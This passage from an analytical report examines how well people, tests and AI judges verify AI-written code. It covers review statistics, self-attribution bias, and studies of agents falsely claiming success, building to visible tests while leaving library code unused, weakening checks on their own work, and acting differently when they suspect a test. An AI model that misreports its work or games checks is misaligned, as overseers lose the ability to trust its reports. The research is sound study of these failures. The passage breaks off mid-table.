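Evidence from finished code is less direct because nobody plants the faults. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the share of pull requests at Anthropic receiving substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced an AI reviewer. The AI can't approve changes, so a person still does. Code output per engineer had grown by 200% in a year, and the company's customers reported that reviewers skimmed many pull requests instead of reading them closely.

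A reviewer who reads a good change closely may have nothing to add, so the 16% doesn't mean that people ignored the other 84%. The rise to 54% is more informative because, if the changes were similar before and after and the AI's comments were worth making, human reviewers had been commenting on only about three in ten of the changes that deserved a comment.

Both conditions are uncertain. As evidence that the comments are good, Anthropic notes that engineers marked less than 1% of the AI's findings as incorrect. But an engineer might ignore a doubtful finding without marking it, so the true error rate could be higher. The 54% also doesn't show that people now read more closely, because it includes the AI's comments, and a reviewer who finds those already on the page could just as well read less.

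*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) asked 239 practitioners how they review pull requests, using the same questions for human-written and AI-written ones. The respondents reported stricter standards for AI. If part of a change was probably fine but they couldn't verify it in time, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written request, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. Only 5.5% said they would approve an AI-written request and document the doubt, compared with 19.8% for a human-written one.

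The respondents also wanted different evidence before approving AI-written requests. For human-written requests, the most common reason to feel ready to approve was that tests covered the risky behaviour (41.0%). For AI-written requests, only 23.8% chose this, and 55.2% wanted to reason through all the critical cases themselves. More of them ran or inspected tests when the code came from an AI (65.0%, compared with 52.1%), but they didn't regard passing tests as enough, and some described AI-written tests as superficial.

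It's less clear that respondents do the reasoning they describe. When Rahman and colleagues asked how they verify difficult logic, fewer chose mental simulation for AI-written requests (46.2%) than for human-written ones (56.4%). More chose partly rewriting the logic, a demanding check, for AI-written requests (20.5%) than for human-written ones (11.1%), but they were still a minority.

The respondents also ranked eight review activities by the time they spend on each. The table gives average ranks, with 1 for the most time and 8 for the least:

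| Activity | Human-written requests | AI-written requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding the intent from the description | 2.98 | 4.01 |
| Reasoning about difficult logic | 3.18 | 3.18 |
| Inspecting the surrounding context | 3.86 | 3.42 |
| Checking tests for risky behaviour | 3.87 | 3.38 |
| Weighing design and maintainability | 4.75 | 5.30 |
| Writing feedback | 5.25 | 6.06 |
| Running the code | 5.98 | 4.91 |
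| Coordinating with others | 6.12 | 5.74 |

Running the code rose only from seventh to fifth in the ranking. Understanding the intent fell from first to fourth, and design and feedback also fell. Ranks don't measure time, so a reviewer could spend as long as before on a lower-ranked activity. If the order reflects practice, reviewers of AI-written code do relatively more verification and less of the work that teaches people and spreads understanding.

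The respondents appear to be the same people whom the team surveyed for *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, so the two papers aren't independent evidence. In that paper, Rahman and colleagues found that before reviewers spend effort on an AI-written request, they want it to have a limited scope, as well as an explanation, evidence of testing and somebody to take responsibility. When judging newcomers, respondents cared more about visible participation in the current review than about a good profile. Reviewers use these conditions to decide whether a request is worth reading, before they know if it works, so a correct change can fail all of them.

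All of this evidence is self-reported, and the pilots who shut down an engine also gave the right answers on a questionnaire. Experiments on real decisions offer weaker evidence than these self-reports that people treat AI's code more strictly. In one by Singh and colleagues, cited by Rahman and colleagues, 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code revision labeled as human or AI, and the label had no statistically supported effect. In a smaller study of 28 participants, Tang and colleagues found that those who knew a language model had written the code put more effort into some forms of validation and performed better. So knowing that code comes from an AI may change how people work on it without reliably changing whether they accept it.

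### Which checks survive when there is too much to check

Claude Code users seem to take approving plans seriously. They reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. A plan describes the task in terms the user cares about, and there are far fewer plans than commands. Some rejections may only mean that the user changed their mind, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch bad plans, but it does suggest that they read them. If the manager in the billing example were shown a plan to take 10% off the invoice total, they would have a real chance to remember the installation fee.

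People's checks weaken when the work is harder, as well as when there is more of it. Singh and colleagues found that developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. In Anthropic's data on agents that other companies build with its models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic notes that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Claude made these classifications from limited information, and a person may check the finished work later. But if the pattern is right, people are least involved in the steps of tasks whose finished work is hardest to judge.

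For finished code, running the program and inspecting its tests look fairly robust, at least by reviewers' own account. Both produce a visible result without requiring the reviewer to follow every line. Asking for clarification looks less robust. To verify difficult logic, 70.9% of respondents ask the author of a human-written request, but only 50.0% ask the person who prompted an AI-written one. Tests that repeat the manager's mistake will pass however often a reviewer runs them, while one question about what the discount should cover might expose it.

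## How well does an AI judge whether its own work is done?

AI agents are usually right when they report that a task is finished, but they are wrong too often for anyone to accept important work on their report alone. In a large set of simulated customer-service tasks, about 7% of agents' reports of success were false. Asking the agent to check again doesn't reliably fix this, because language models tend to judge a mistake they have just made more leniently than the same mistake in a new conversation.

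### How an agent decides to stop

An agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program that runs the model in a loop. For the billing change, the loop works like this:

1. The program sends the model the manager's request, the conversation so far and a list of available tools.
2. The model replies with a tool call, such as an instruction to open the invoice code, or with a message to the user.
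3. If the reply contains a tool call, the program carries it out, adds the result to the conversation and goes back to the first step.
4. If the reply contains only a message, the loop ends and the manager reads it.

In this basic design, the agent stops when the model writes a closing message instead of calling another tool. A careful model will have run the tests first, but the loop doesn't require it to. Osmani's *Practical Loop Engineering* quotes an example from Anthropic in which a user asks for a like button. Claude reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and "hands back something it believes works". The user then checks the button by hand.

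### Who makes the stopping decision

Products differ in whether the model that did the work also decides if it is done. The table draws on Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, which documents the options in Claude Code, and VentureBeat's comparison of other companies' tools.

| Tool or setting | Who decides that the work is done |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Code without a goal | The model doing the work |
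| Claude Code's `/loop`, which repeats a prompt at intervals | The user, or the model doing the work |
| Claude Code's `/goal` | A separate model, using a condition that the user wrote |
| Claude Code's Stop hook | The user's own script or prompt |
| OpenAI's agent loop | The model doing the work, though users can add an evaluator |
| LangGraph and Google's Agent Development Kit | Whatever the developer builds |

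With Claude Code's `/goal`, the user writes a condition such as "all billing tests pass". Each time the agent finishes a turn, Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation to a small, fast model, by default Anthropic's Haiku. This model judges whether the condition is met, not yet met, or impossible, and gives a short reason. If the condition is not yet met, the agent starts another turn with the reason as guidance. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a written condition means the agent doesn't have to decide what is "good enough", which might lead it to stop early.

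Sean Brownell of the software company Sprinklr told VentureBeat that "the model doing the work is the worst judge of whether it's done". Brownell thinks a separate evaluator suits tasks whose completion can be checked, such as repairing a broken test suite, but would rather have a person decide whether work that needs design judgement is done.

The evaluator has a fresh view of the work, but it can't run commands or open files, so it judges only what the agent has put into the conversation. If the agent runs the billing tests, the evaluator can read the results, but it can't check a bare claim that the tests pass. Anthropic therefore advises users to state how the agent should prove that it has met the condition, for example by running a named test command that must finish without an error.

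The condition also limits which errors the evaluator can detect. If the condition leaves out the installation fee, as the manager's request did, the evaluator will pass the faulty discount.

### Models go easier on their own mistakes

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether a model judges an action differently when the action appears to be its own. They describe the sample as ten models, although they list eleven, all from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI and all released by 2025. The models rated pieces of work in three arrangements:

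- In a fresh context, the work appeared in a new conversation, as something the user had supplied.
- In the same turn, the model produced the work and rated it within a single reply.
- In the previous turn, the work appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating.

To measure how well a model judges whether its code is correct, the researchers used SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems from public projects. They chose problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that wrong answers would be common enough to study. A model wrote a patch (a small code change) for each problem and estimated the chance that the patch was correct. The project's own tests then showed whether the patch worked.

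GPT-5 judged its own patches more accurately in a fresh context than in the conversation where it wrote them. In a fresh context, its AUROC was 0.99, meaning it rated the working patch higher in about 99 of 100 pairs of working and broken patches. Its AUROC fell to 0.92 when it rated a patch from the previous turn and to 0.89 when it rated one in the same turn.

Ratings of correct patches rose a little and ratings of wrong patches rose more, so the two became harder to tell apart. This is especially harmful in an acceptance step. Suppose a team accepts every patch that scores at least 7 out of 10, and a typical wrong patch scores 5 in a fresh context. If self-review adds two points to wrong patches, the team will start accepting them under the same rule.

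The effect was even larger in some safety tests. In one, Khullar and colleagues planted code comments that looked like maintainers' notes and encouraged insecure programming. They kept the cases where a model followed this advice, then asked whether the resulting patch should be approved. Self-attribution made approval five times as likely in one of these settings. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk from a leaked confidential document as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but as 0 when the leak was its own earlier action. Large swings in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

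### What causes the bias

Telling a model who wrote the work made little difference to its ratings. When Khullar and colleagues presented insecure patches in a fresh context and varied only the stated author, each model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point on the ten-point scale. Ratings shifted substantially when the patch appeared in the conversation as the model's own output. These results therefore give no reason to expect that a developer could remove the bias by adding a sentence such as "another programmer wrote this" to the follow-up question.

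The bias was also much weaker when the researchers put another model's patch where the model's own reply would normally appear. So the format alone doesn't explain the bias, and models seem to recognise their own work in some way. The researchers compare the effect to people's habit of defending choices they have made, but they don't establish what happens inside the model.

The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different amounts of hidden reasoning before it rated the security of code. They found no consistent change in the bias, though it weakened in some cases with long reasoning. They suggest this happened because the reasoning text disappears from the conversation afterwards, so the remaining output looks less like something the model has just produced.

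The work stays the same and only its place in the conversation changes, so at least one of the two ratings must be wrong. This differs from self-preference, in which a model picks its own answer over a competitor's, because self-preference can be harmless if the model's answer really is better.

### Why tests on fixed examples overrate a self-reviewer

A natural way to test a self-reviewer is to collect patches whose correctness is already known, paste each one into the conversation as if the model had written it, and ask for a rating. Khullar and colleagues did this by having Claude Sonnet 4 rate GPT-5's patches. The AUROC was 0.99 in both self-review formats, which would lead a developer to conclude that self-review works as well as a fresh look.

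After release, the model rates patches it has just written itself, and the bias appears. GPT-5's scores of 0.89 and 0.92 on its own patches better reflect that situation. Part of the gap between 0.99 and 0.89 could reflect differences between the two raters, but GPT-5 also scored 0.99 when it saw its patches in a fresh context. Across many pairs of models, the bias was strongest when a model rated its own output.

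The developer would probably also set the pass threshold too low. A threshold that rejects nearly all bad patches in the fixed test will let more of them through in use, because the model now scores its own bad patches higher.

The remedy is to move the work into a new conversation before asking for a verdict, as `/goal` does. But developers have a reason to ask in the same conversation instead, because it costs less to reuse computation the provider has already done.

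The experiments used short tasks with simple prompts. A coding agent may work for hours and lose parts of its early conversation, which could strengthen or weaken the bias. The models tested have also since been superseded, and a newer one might show less bias. Still, developers can't rule out the bias with the usual fixed tests, because those tests miss it.

### Reports of success that the database contradicts

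Those experiments asked each model for a rating, but in ordinary use nobody asks, and the agent's judgement of its own work appears in its closing message. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared such messages with what the agents had done. An airline agent might write that it has changed a booking and refunded $686 when the database contains no such refund. Such a false success is harder to notice than a crash because the customer leaves satisfied.

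Most of the data comes from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. A program plays the customer, and the agent talks to it and uses tools to change records. The benchmark then compares the final records with the correct ones. Advani collected 9,876 runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The agents succeeded in 8,146 runs and failed in 1,730.

Advani used a program to sort the failures by phrases in the agent's closing message, such as "has been processed" or "I cannot". The agent claimed success in 616 failures and admitted failure or handed the customer over to a person in 753. The other 361 were ambiguous. Advani checked 200 cases by hand and agreed with the program's labels 91.5% of the time.

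| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False successes as a share of failures | False successes as a share of all runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 6% |

(Advani also gives the retail share as 48%. The last column follows from the others.)

Agents falsely claimed success in about one in ten airline and retail runs, and in about 6% of runs overall. The figure of nearly half for airline and retail is a share of failed runs, not of all runs.

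Someone deciding whether to trust an agent's report of success needs to know how often such reports are false. If every successful run ended with a claim of success, agents made 8,762 clear claims of success, of which 616 (7%) were false. Counting all the ambiguous messages as false claims would raise this to about 11%. Both figures are below the agents' overall failure rate of 17.5%, so a task was more likely to have succeeded if the agent said it had.

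The telecom figure may be low because the simulated customer can also check and change things, for example on their own phone, which makes a false claim easier to expose. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the records. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis, because telecom is the only domain in the data with this setup, had just 15 false successes, and may differ in other ways.

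The share of failures that were false successes varied widely between models. It was 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that reasons at length before it answers. In its false successes, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to reason that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. As in the experiments on self-attribution, more reasoning did not make up for failing to check the result.

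### The same pattern in older coding agents

Sorting failures by their wording can go wrong when an agent phrases things oddly. Advani therefore also looked at AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to use simulated email, payment, music and shopping apps. When the agents finish, they can record either "success" or "fail" in a database, so nobody has to interpret a message.

The agents had recorded "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status. This figure needs more caution than the ones from tau2-bench. Because the sample contains only failed runs, it can't be used to calculate the share of all tasks that ended in false success. Advani also excluded runs with no recorded status and two agent designs that always recorded success on completion. The models, which include GPT-4-Turbo and LLaMA-3, are several generations old.

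False successes made up 88% of failures on the easiest AppWorld tasks and 70% on the hardest. This doesn't mean easy tasks are riskier, because agents presumably fail fewer of them and so could still produce fewer false successes overall.

### What AI judges made of the reports

A company could ask another AI to read the record of each run and decide whether the agent had succeeded. Advani tried this with five judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, and several kinds of instructions. On tau2-bench, the best AUROC for telling false successes from real ones was 0.64, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved with the agent's closing message removed. Giving that judge the full task specification, which the agent never had, produced an AUROC of 0.63.

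The judges seem to have relied on confident language. Three of them rated failed runs as more complete when the runs contained phrases like "successfully updated" than when the agent admitted failure, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The best judge on AppWorld reached an AUROC of only 0.54, but this is weak evidence against AI judges because even a perfect judge would have scored 0.5. Every run in that test had failed, and Advani asked the judges whether the agent had completed its task, so a perfect judge would have answered no each time and given every run the same score. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 0.27 with a checklist is stronger evidence, because it means the model usually rated the false successes as more complete than the admitted failures.

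Simple classifiers did better than the judges. Advani trained them to detect false success from counts of words and short phrases or from the sequence of tool calls. On tasks not seen in training, they reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tau2-bench and 0.95 on AppWorld. The comparison with the judges is reasonable on tau2-bench but not on AppWorld, where Advani trained the classifier to identify which failed agents had claimed success but asked the judges a different question.

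Advani also reports that if a company sent the most suspicious 10% of tau2-bench runs to a person, the classifier would find 72% of false successes and the best judge 13%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the published rates imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's set of runs and about 45% of the judge's. On the judge's set, even a perfect judge would find less than a quarter of the false successes if it flagged only 10% of runs. The classifier still looks better by AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common false successes are, but the 72% and 13% figures overstate its practical advantage.

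Half of the runs the classifiers flagged at the 10% setting were false alarms. When Advani trained them on airline tasks and tested them on retail ones, or the reverse, their AUROC fell to 0.66–0.70 because they had learned the vocabulary of one business. Rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style changed the verdicts of both classifiers and judges in roughly 20–25% of cases.

GPT-5's 0.99 in a fresh context and the best score of 0.64 here come from quite different tasks. GPT-5 read the patch itself, which contains most of what a reader needs to decide whether it works. Advani's judges read an account of a conversation, where the fact they needed, whether the records ended up right, may be missing or buried in a tool's output. The evaluator behind `/goal` has a similar problem whenever the agent hasn't shown its evidence. Whether AI judges do better when they can run tests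 is a question for the comparison of tests and second models with human judges.

### Reports of success in real coding sessions

Benchmarks give agents a fixed task and a known answer. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), Tang, Chen and colleagues instead studied 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 public projects, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. They used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done, then removed those the conversation didn't support in a second pass. That left 16,118 episodes. Two experts read 200 of them and judged 93% to be genuine.

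The agent misreported its own work in 22.58% of the episodes. Typically, it said a feature worked and the developer replied that it still failed, or it claimed that an upload or test had succeeded when the next turn showed otherwise.

The 23% is a share of complaints, not of sessions. It corresponds to about 3,640 episodes in which agents misreported their work, so at most 18% of sessions contained one, and fewer if some sessions contained several.

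The researchers also counted a false report of success only if the developer objected to it in the conversation. They therefore missed cases where the developer believed the report, or noticed the fault and fixed it without comment. The false reports that nobody notices matter most for acceptance, and this method can't detect them.

In 2026, another group of researchers looked for misrepresentation directly by having an AI judge read 8,600 real coding sessions and compare what the agent told the user with what the record showed. About 2% of sessions contained a serious case, in which the agent invented results, blatantly misled the user in some other way, or made a false claim that had serious consequences, such as untested code going live. In a similar share of sessions, agents seriously weakened a check on their own work.

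The 2% is much lower than the 22.58% mainly because it measures only serious cases, as a share of all sessions, while Tang and colleagues count cases of any size as a share of complaints. The judge could also catch false reports that the user never noticed. The two studies aren't independent, because both draw on *SWE-chat*, a collection of about 6,000 sessions from open-source developers. Neither rate can be compared directly with the 6% from tau2-bench, where each run is one short task and a program checks the result against a known answer.

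Agents rarely corrected their own mistakes in these records. In the 1,504 episodes where Tang and colleagues could see a resolution, the agent corrected itself unprompted in 3% and after the developer objected in 91%. These figures make agents look worse than they are, because developers have no reason to complain about a mistake that the agent fixes before they see it. For malformed commands and similar slips, agents corrected themselves in about a fifth of resolved cases. A failed command usually produces an immediate error message, whereas a feature that looks wrong on the screen produces none.

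Complaints per turn fell between February 2025 and April 2026 while misreporting made up a growing share of them, so false reports didn't necessarily become more common. When Tang and colleagues analysed editor-based and command-line agents separately, the growth in that share wasn't statistically significant in either group. They suggest that training rewards working code, which tests can measure, more than honest reports, which are harder to score.

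### Do newer models report more honestly?

Most of the models in these studies have successors, and Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) suggest that the successors are better. Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.8 much less likely than any earlier model to leave flawed code unreported. Digital Applied (2026) reports that in Anthropic's test, 4.6% of code summaries by Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. The test was probably designed to tempt models into dishonesty, given a rate as high as 65%, so neither figure estimates how often summaries are dishonest in ordinary work.

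Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is less likely than previous ones to falsely claim that it has completed a task. But it is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When an operator instructs it to assert something it knows to be false, and the harm seems low, it more often complies. The improvement in unprompted reports of completion may therefore not carry over to a customer-service agent instructed to reassure people.

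Reports from daily use are less favourable than the test results. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises Anthropic's account of 886 internal sessions with Claude Mythos 5, the restricted counterpart of Fable 5. Recurring failures included skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI models overselling their work. Its author notes that such problems are probably more common and more visible on the difficult, hard-to-check tasks he gives them, which are also the tasks where a user most needs an accurate report.

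Models can often tell when they are being tested, which may explain some of the difference between tests and daily use. Anthropic found that awareness of a test appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses this finding and objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If models report more carefully when they suspect a test, the improvement in the system cards would overstate the improvement users get.

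How an AI decides when to stop also still needs attention. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* advised users who find that "a turn ends before the work is done".

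## Can tests or a second AI replace the human judge?

Tests and AI reviewers can take over much of the checking people do, but neither is a full substitute yet. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked software maintainers to review AI-written changes that had passed a project's tests, and the maintainers would have rejected about half. A second AI catches some defects the first one misses, but fewer than its usual catch rate suggests, because AI models tend to make the same mistakes.

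### Changes that pass the tests but aren't fit to merge

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers of three public projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. The changes addressed problems from SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that people screened for unfair tests, and about 90% of the changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

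Maintainers don't always agree about what to merge, so METR also showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged long ago. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore treats 68% as a full score, so a model whose changes they accept 34% of the time scores 50%. The models scored 35 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests before this adjustment, and still scored 24 points lower after it.

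Some of the rejections were only for code quality problems, such as verbose code or a failure to follow the project's conventions. In other cases the change passed the tests but broke something else or didn't fix the original problem.

The comparison disadvantaged the agents because they had only one attempt and couldn't respond to comments as a human developer would. Better prompting might also fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may have narrowed since. But newer models still fall short on other work that people judge. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

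Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that tests from public projects can be too strict because developers wrote them to check one particular change, and another correct solution may behave differently. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample, where maintainers looked at failing changes for 27 problems and found only one whose tests had rejected a valid solution.

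A test result also has to affect the decision. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined 300 cases in which coding agents' work fell short. In at least 43 of them, the agent's own test output named a test that the work also failed in final grading, and the agent's last mention of that test still reported a failure. A rule that blocks the merge until the test passes would help in such cases without requiring anyone's judgement.

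### Building to the test

If an agent can run the acceptance tests while it works, it may aim for a passing score and neglect the rest of the request. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) studied this at Microsoft with two coding agents, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5. The agents were given a working data table built in the web framework React and had to rebuild it in another framework, Angular, as a library, a set of components that other developers could reuse in their own programs.

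The researchers had 222 tests of the table's behaviour, such as whether a click sorts a column. Because a library does nothing until a program uses it, the tests ran against a small demonstration page. Each agent did the task three times under each of three conditions:

| Access to the tests | Claude's scores | GPT's scores | Runs with part of the library unused or missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
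| None | 165, 177, 189 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 6 |
| Could run them, with a warning not to treat them as the goal | 222, 222, 222 | 161, 221, 222 | 2 of 6 |
| Could run them, without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 221, 221, 222 | 5 of 6 |

Agents with access could see the name of each test and whether it passed, but not its code. Without access, they built real libraries that lacked between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviours. With access, they almost always reached a perfect or nearly perfect score, but in 7 of the 12 runs they had put some of the behaviour directly into the demonstration page. The corresponding part of the library was either missing or present but unused. (The GPT run that scored 161 had access but never ran the tests, and its library was sound.)

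To confirm that a part was unused, Ma and colleagues disabled it and reran the tests. In one GPT run they disabled the library's code for resizing columns, and all 29 resizing tests still passed. When they did the same in a Claude run that used its library properly, 12 of the 29 failed.

The agents' closing messages didn't reveal the problem. In one run, GPT-5.5 reported delivering components for sorting, selection and resizing, but it had written a single 1,758-line file instead of a library.

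Eighteen runs of one task can show that this happens, but not how often it happens elsewhere, which Ma and colleagues leave open. The last two conditions also differed in more than the warning, so the rise from two runs to five doesn't measure the warning's effect.

### Satisfying a check and satisfying a request

The 222 tests were fair, since a correct library would pass all of them. They also improved the agents' work, which had almost no missing behaviours once the agents could run the tests. But the written task also required reusable components, which no test checked for. A check covers only some of the results of fulfilling a request, so an agent can pass it without doing what was asked.

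People could make the same mistake. A reviewer would probably notice that the project with no library lacked one, but might approve a project with a complete-looking library and a perfect score without checking whether the page used the library. Software can detect the fault too, since the researchers found it with a mechanical audit, but somebody first had to suspect that it might exist. A team that has seen the fault once can add a check for it.

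Another remedy is to hide some tests from the agent. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for long coding tasks, gives the agent tests of individual features and withholds tests that combine them. For a database program, the visible tests cover query commands separately, and the hidden tests use several in one query. A large difference between the two scores suggests that the agent tailored its code to the visible tests. Hidden tests still can't cover a requirement that their author didn't think of, such as the exception for the installation fee in the billing example.

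### Why two approvals may be worth little more than one

A team could instead ask a second AI to review the work and accept it only if both judges approve. How much this helps depends on whether they miss the same defects. Let m₁ and m₂ be the shares of defective items that each judge misses, and ρ the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

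The first term is the answer for independent judges. The second adds the overlap, which equals the correlation multiplied by the standard deviation of each judge's misses. (For an event that happens with probability m, the standard deviation is √(m(1 − m)).) If each judge misses 20% of defects:

| Correlation between misses | Defects that both judges miss | Second judge's catch rate on defects the first missed |
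| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 7.2% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

If the two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, three times as many defects escape as with independent judges, so agreement between the judges is weaker evidence that a change is good. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 changes are defective and that both judges approve all the good ones. After one judge's approval, 2.2% of the approved changes are defective. A second approval reduces this to 0.4% if the judges are independent, but only to 1.3% if the correlation is 0.5.

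If both judges lack the information needed to spot the defect, they will miss it every time. However many AIs review the billing change, they will all approve it if they see only the manager's request.

### How often AI judges make the same mistakes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. In the main experiment, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

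The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. To convert this into a number of independent votes, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics, in which k is the number of judges and ρ their average correlation:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For nine judges, this gives about 2.2. If the average correlation ρ stays the same, adding more judges can't raise the total above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

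Even when all nine models gave the same answer, as they did on 319 items, that answer was wrong about 9% of the time.

Human readers often disagree about these sentence pairs too, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. Human annotators also shared errors, though fewer, and the comparable figure for them was 5.8 effective votes. This comparison somewhat favours people, because the correct answers were set by a human majority, so a mistake that most people make would count as correct.

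Other studies found the same problem with different tasks and judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had ten judges compare pairs of chatbot answers. The average correlation between judges was about 0.21, so together they provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster, and found that even the errors of these two kinds of judge were correlated.

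*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that when one model judged another's answers, it marked wrong answers as correct if it would have made the same mistake. Judges therefore gave inflated scores to models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same provider.

None of these studies measured code review, and their correlations cover errors of every kind, while ρ in the formula for escaped defects covers only misses on defective work. The correlations therefore can't directly predict how many bugs two AI reviewers would let through, but they give little reason to assume that the reviewers would miss bugs independently.

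A person can be a more independent second judge than another AI and still catch few of the first AI's mistakes. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the correlation between the AI classifier's misses and the testers' misses works out to only about 0.09. The testers stopped few of the commands that the classifier allowed, mainly because they stopped few commands overall.

### What a different kind of second look adds

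Having a model review its work in a new conversation removes the leniency that models show towards work they have just produced. This is probably the easiest improvement, since a team can use the same model. But the model still has the same gaps in its knowledge, so it may misunderstand a programming interface in the second conversation just as it did in the first.

Using a different model reduces that overlap but doesn't remove it. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, while the average across different models was 0.24. If those figures applied to misses, and each judge missed 20% of defects, switching to a different model would cut the share that both miss from about 10% to about 8%. That is a useful gain, but judges with independent errors would both miss only 4%.

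A judge with access to the running system can gather new evidence, which may matter more than a second opinion on the record of an agent's work. AI judges that read only that record were poor at detecting false success, partly because it may not contain the facts they need. A judge that can open the billing program and create an invoice can check whether invoicing works without relying on the agent's account.

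A model given this access may not use it well. In the runs without access to the 222 tests, Ma and colleagues' agents checked their work with their own tests of small pieces of code, which didn't cover what happens when a user clicks on the table. In one run, Claude considered testing the table in a browser but decided that its existing tests were enough. The reviewer's instructions should therefore include using the product as a customer would. These agents were judging their own work, though, so the study doesn't show how much a separate reviewer would gain from the same access.

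Sometimes the second AI benefits most from access to documents outside the code. If it could read the sales contracts, it might find that the discount excludes the installation fee. It would still have to identify the contracts as relevant, and somebody would need to have written the rule down.

### What AI reviewers do better than tired people

An AI reviewer can read every change with equal attention and follow it into parts of the program that a busy colleague wouldn't open. People can be inconsistent judges. In a METR study, maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had merged, although they were reviewing old code without the usual automatic checks.

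Anthropic's Code Review is one product that uses these advantages. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, check each suspected bug to remove false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes on average. Code Review reports at least one finding on 84% of changes with more than 1,000 altered lines and on 31% of those with fewer than 50.

Small changes can still be dangerous. At Anthropic, a one-line change that looked routine would have broken a service's login system. The AI flagged it, and the engineer later said they wouldn't have caught it alone. In a customer's storage software, the AI checked code next to the change and found an older bug that was repeatedly erasing stored encryption keys. A person reading only the changed lines would be unlikely to find it.

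These are a vendor's chosen examples, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) also gives a broader estimate that about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai would never have reached users if the AI had reviewed every change. All of these bugs had escaped the checks in place at the time, so catching a third would be a real improvement. At the advertised $15–25, the review could easily pay for itself. If one change in 100 contains a serious bug that the existing checks miss, and the AI catches a third of those, a $20 review is worthwhile when such a bug costs more than $6,000.

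The estimate supports adding an AI reviewer more than it supports removing the human one. It leaves out the bugs that people caught, some of which an AI working alone might have missed. The AI would also have missed about two-thirds of the bugs in the analysis. The estimate also depends on engineers acting on the AI's warnings.

### Pull requests that only bots reviewed

Developers of public projects often don't act on such warnings. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Ferdous and colleagues, 2026) cites a large analysis in which developers addressed 60% of human reviewers' comments but only 0.9% to 19.2% of comments from AI review tools, depending on the tool.

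Their own study covers 3,109 pull requests that coding agents had written. The main comparison uses the requests that received comments but no formal approval, rejection or dismissal:

| Who commented | Requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
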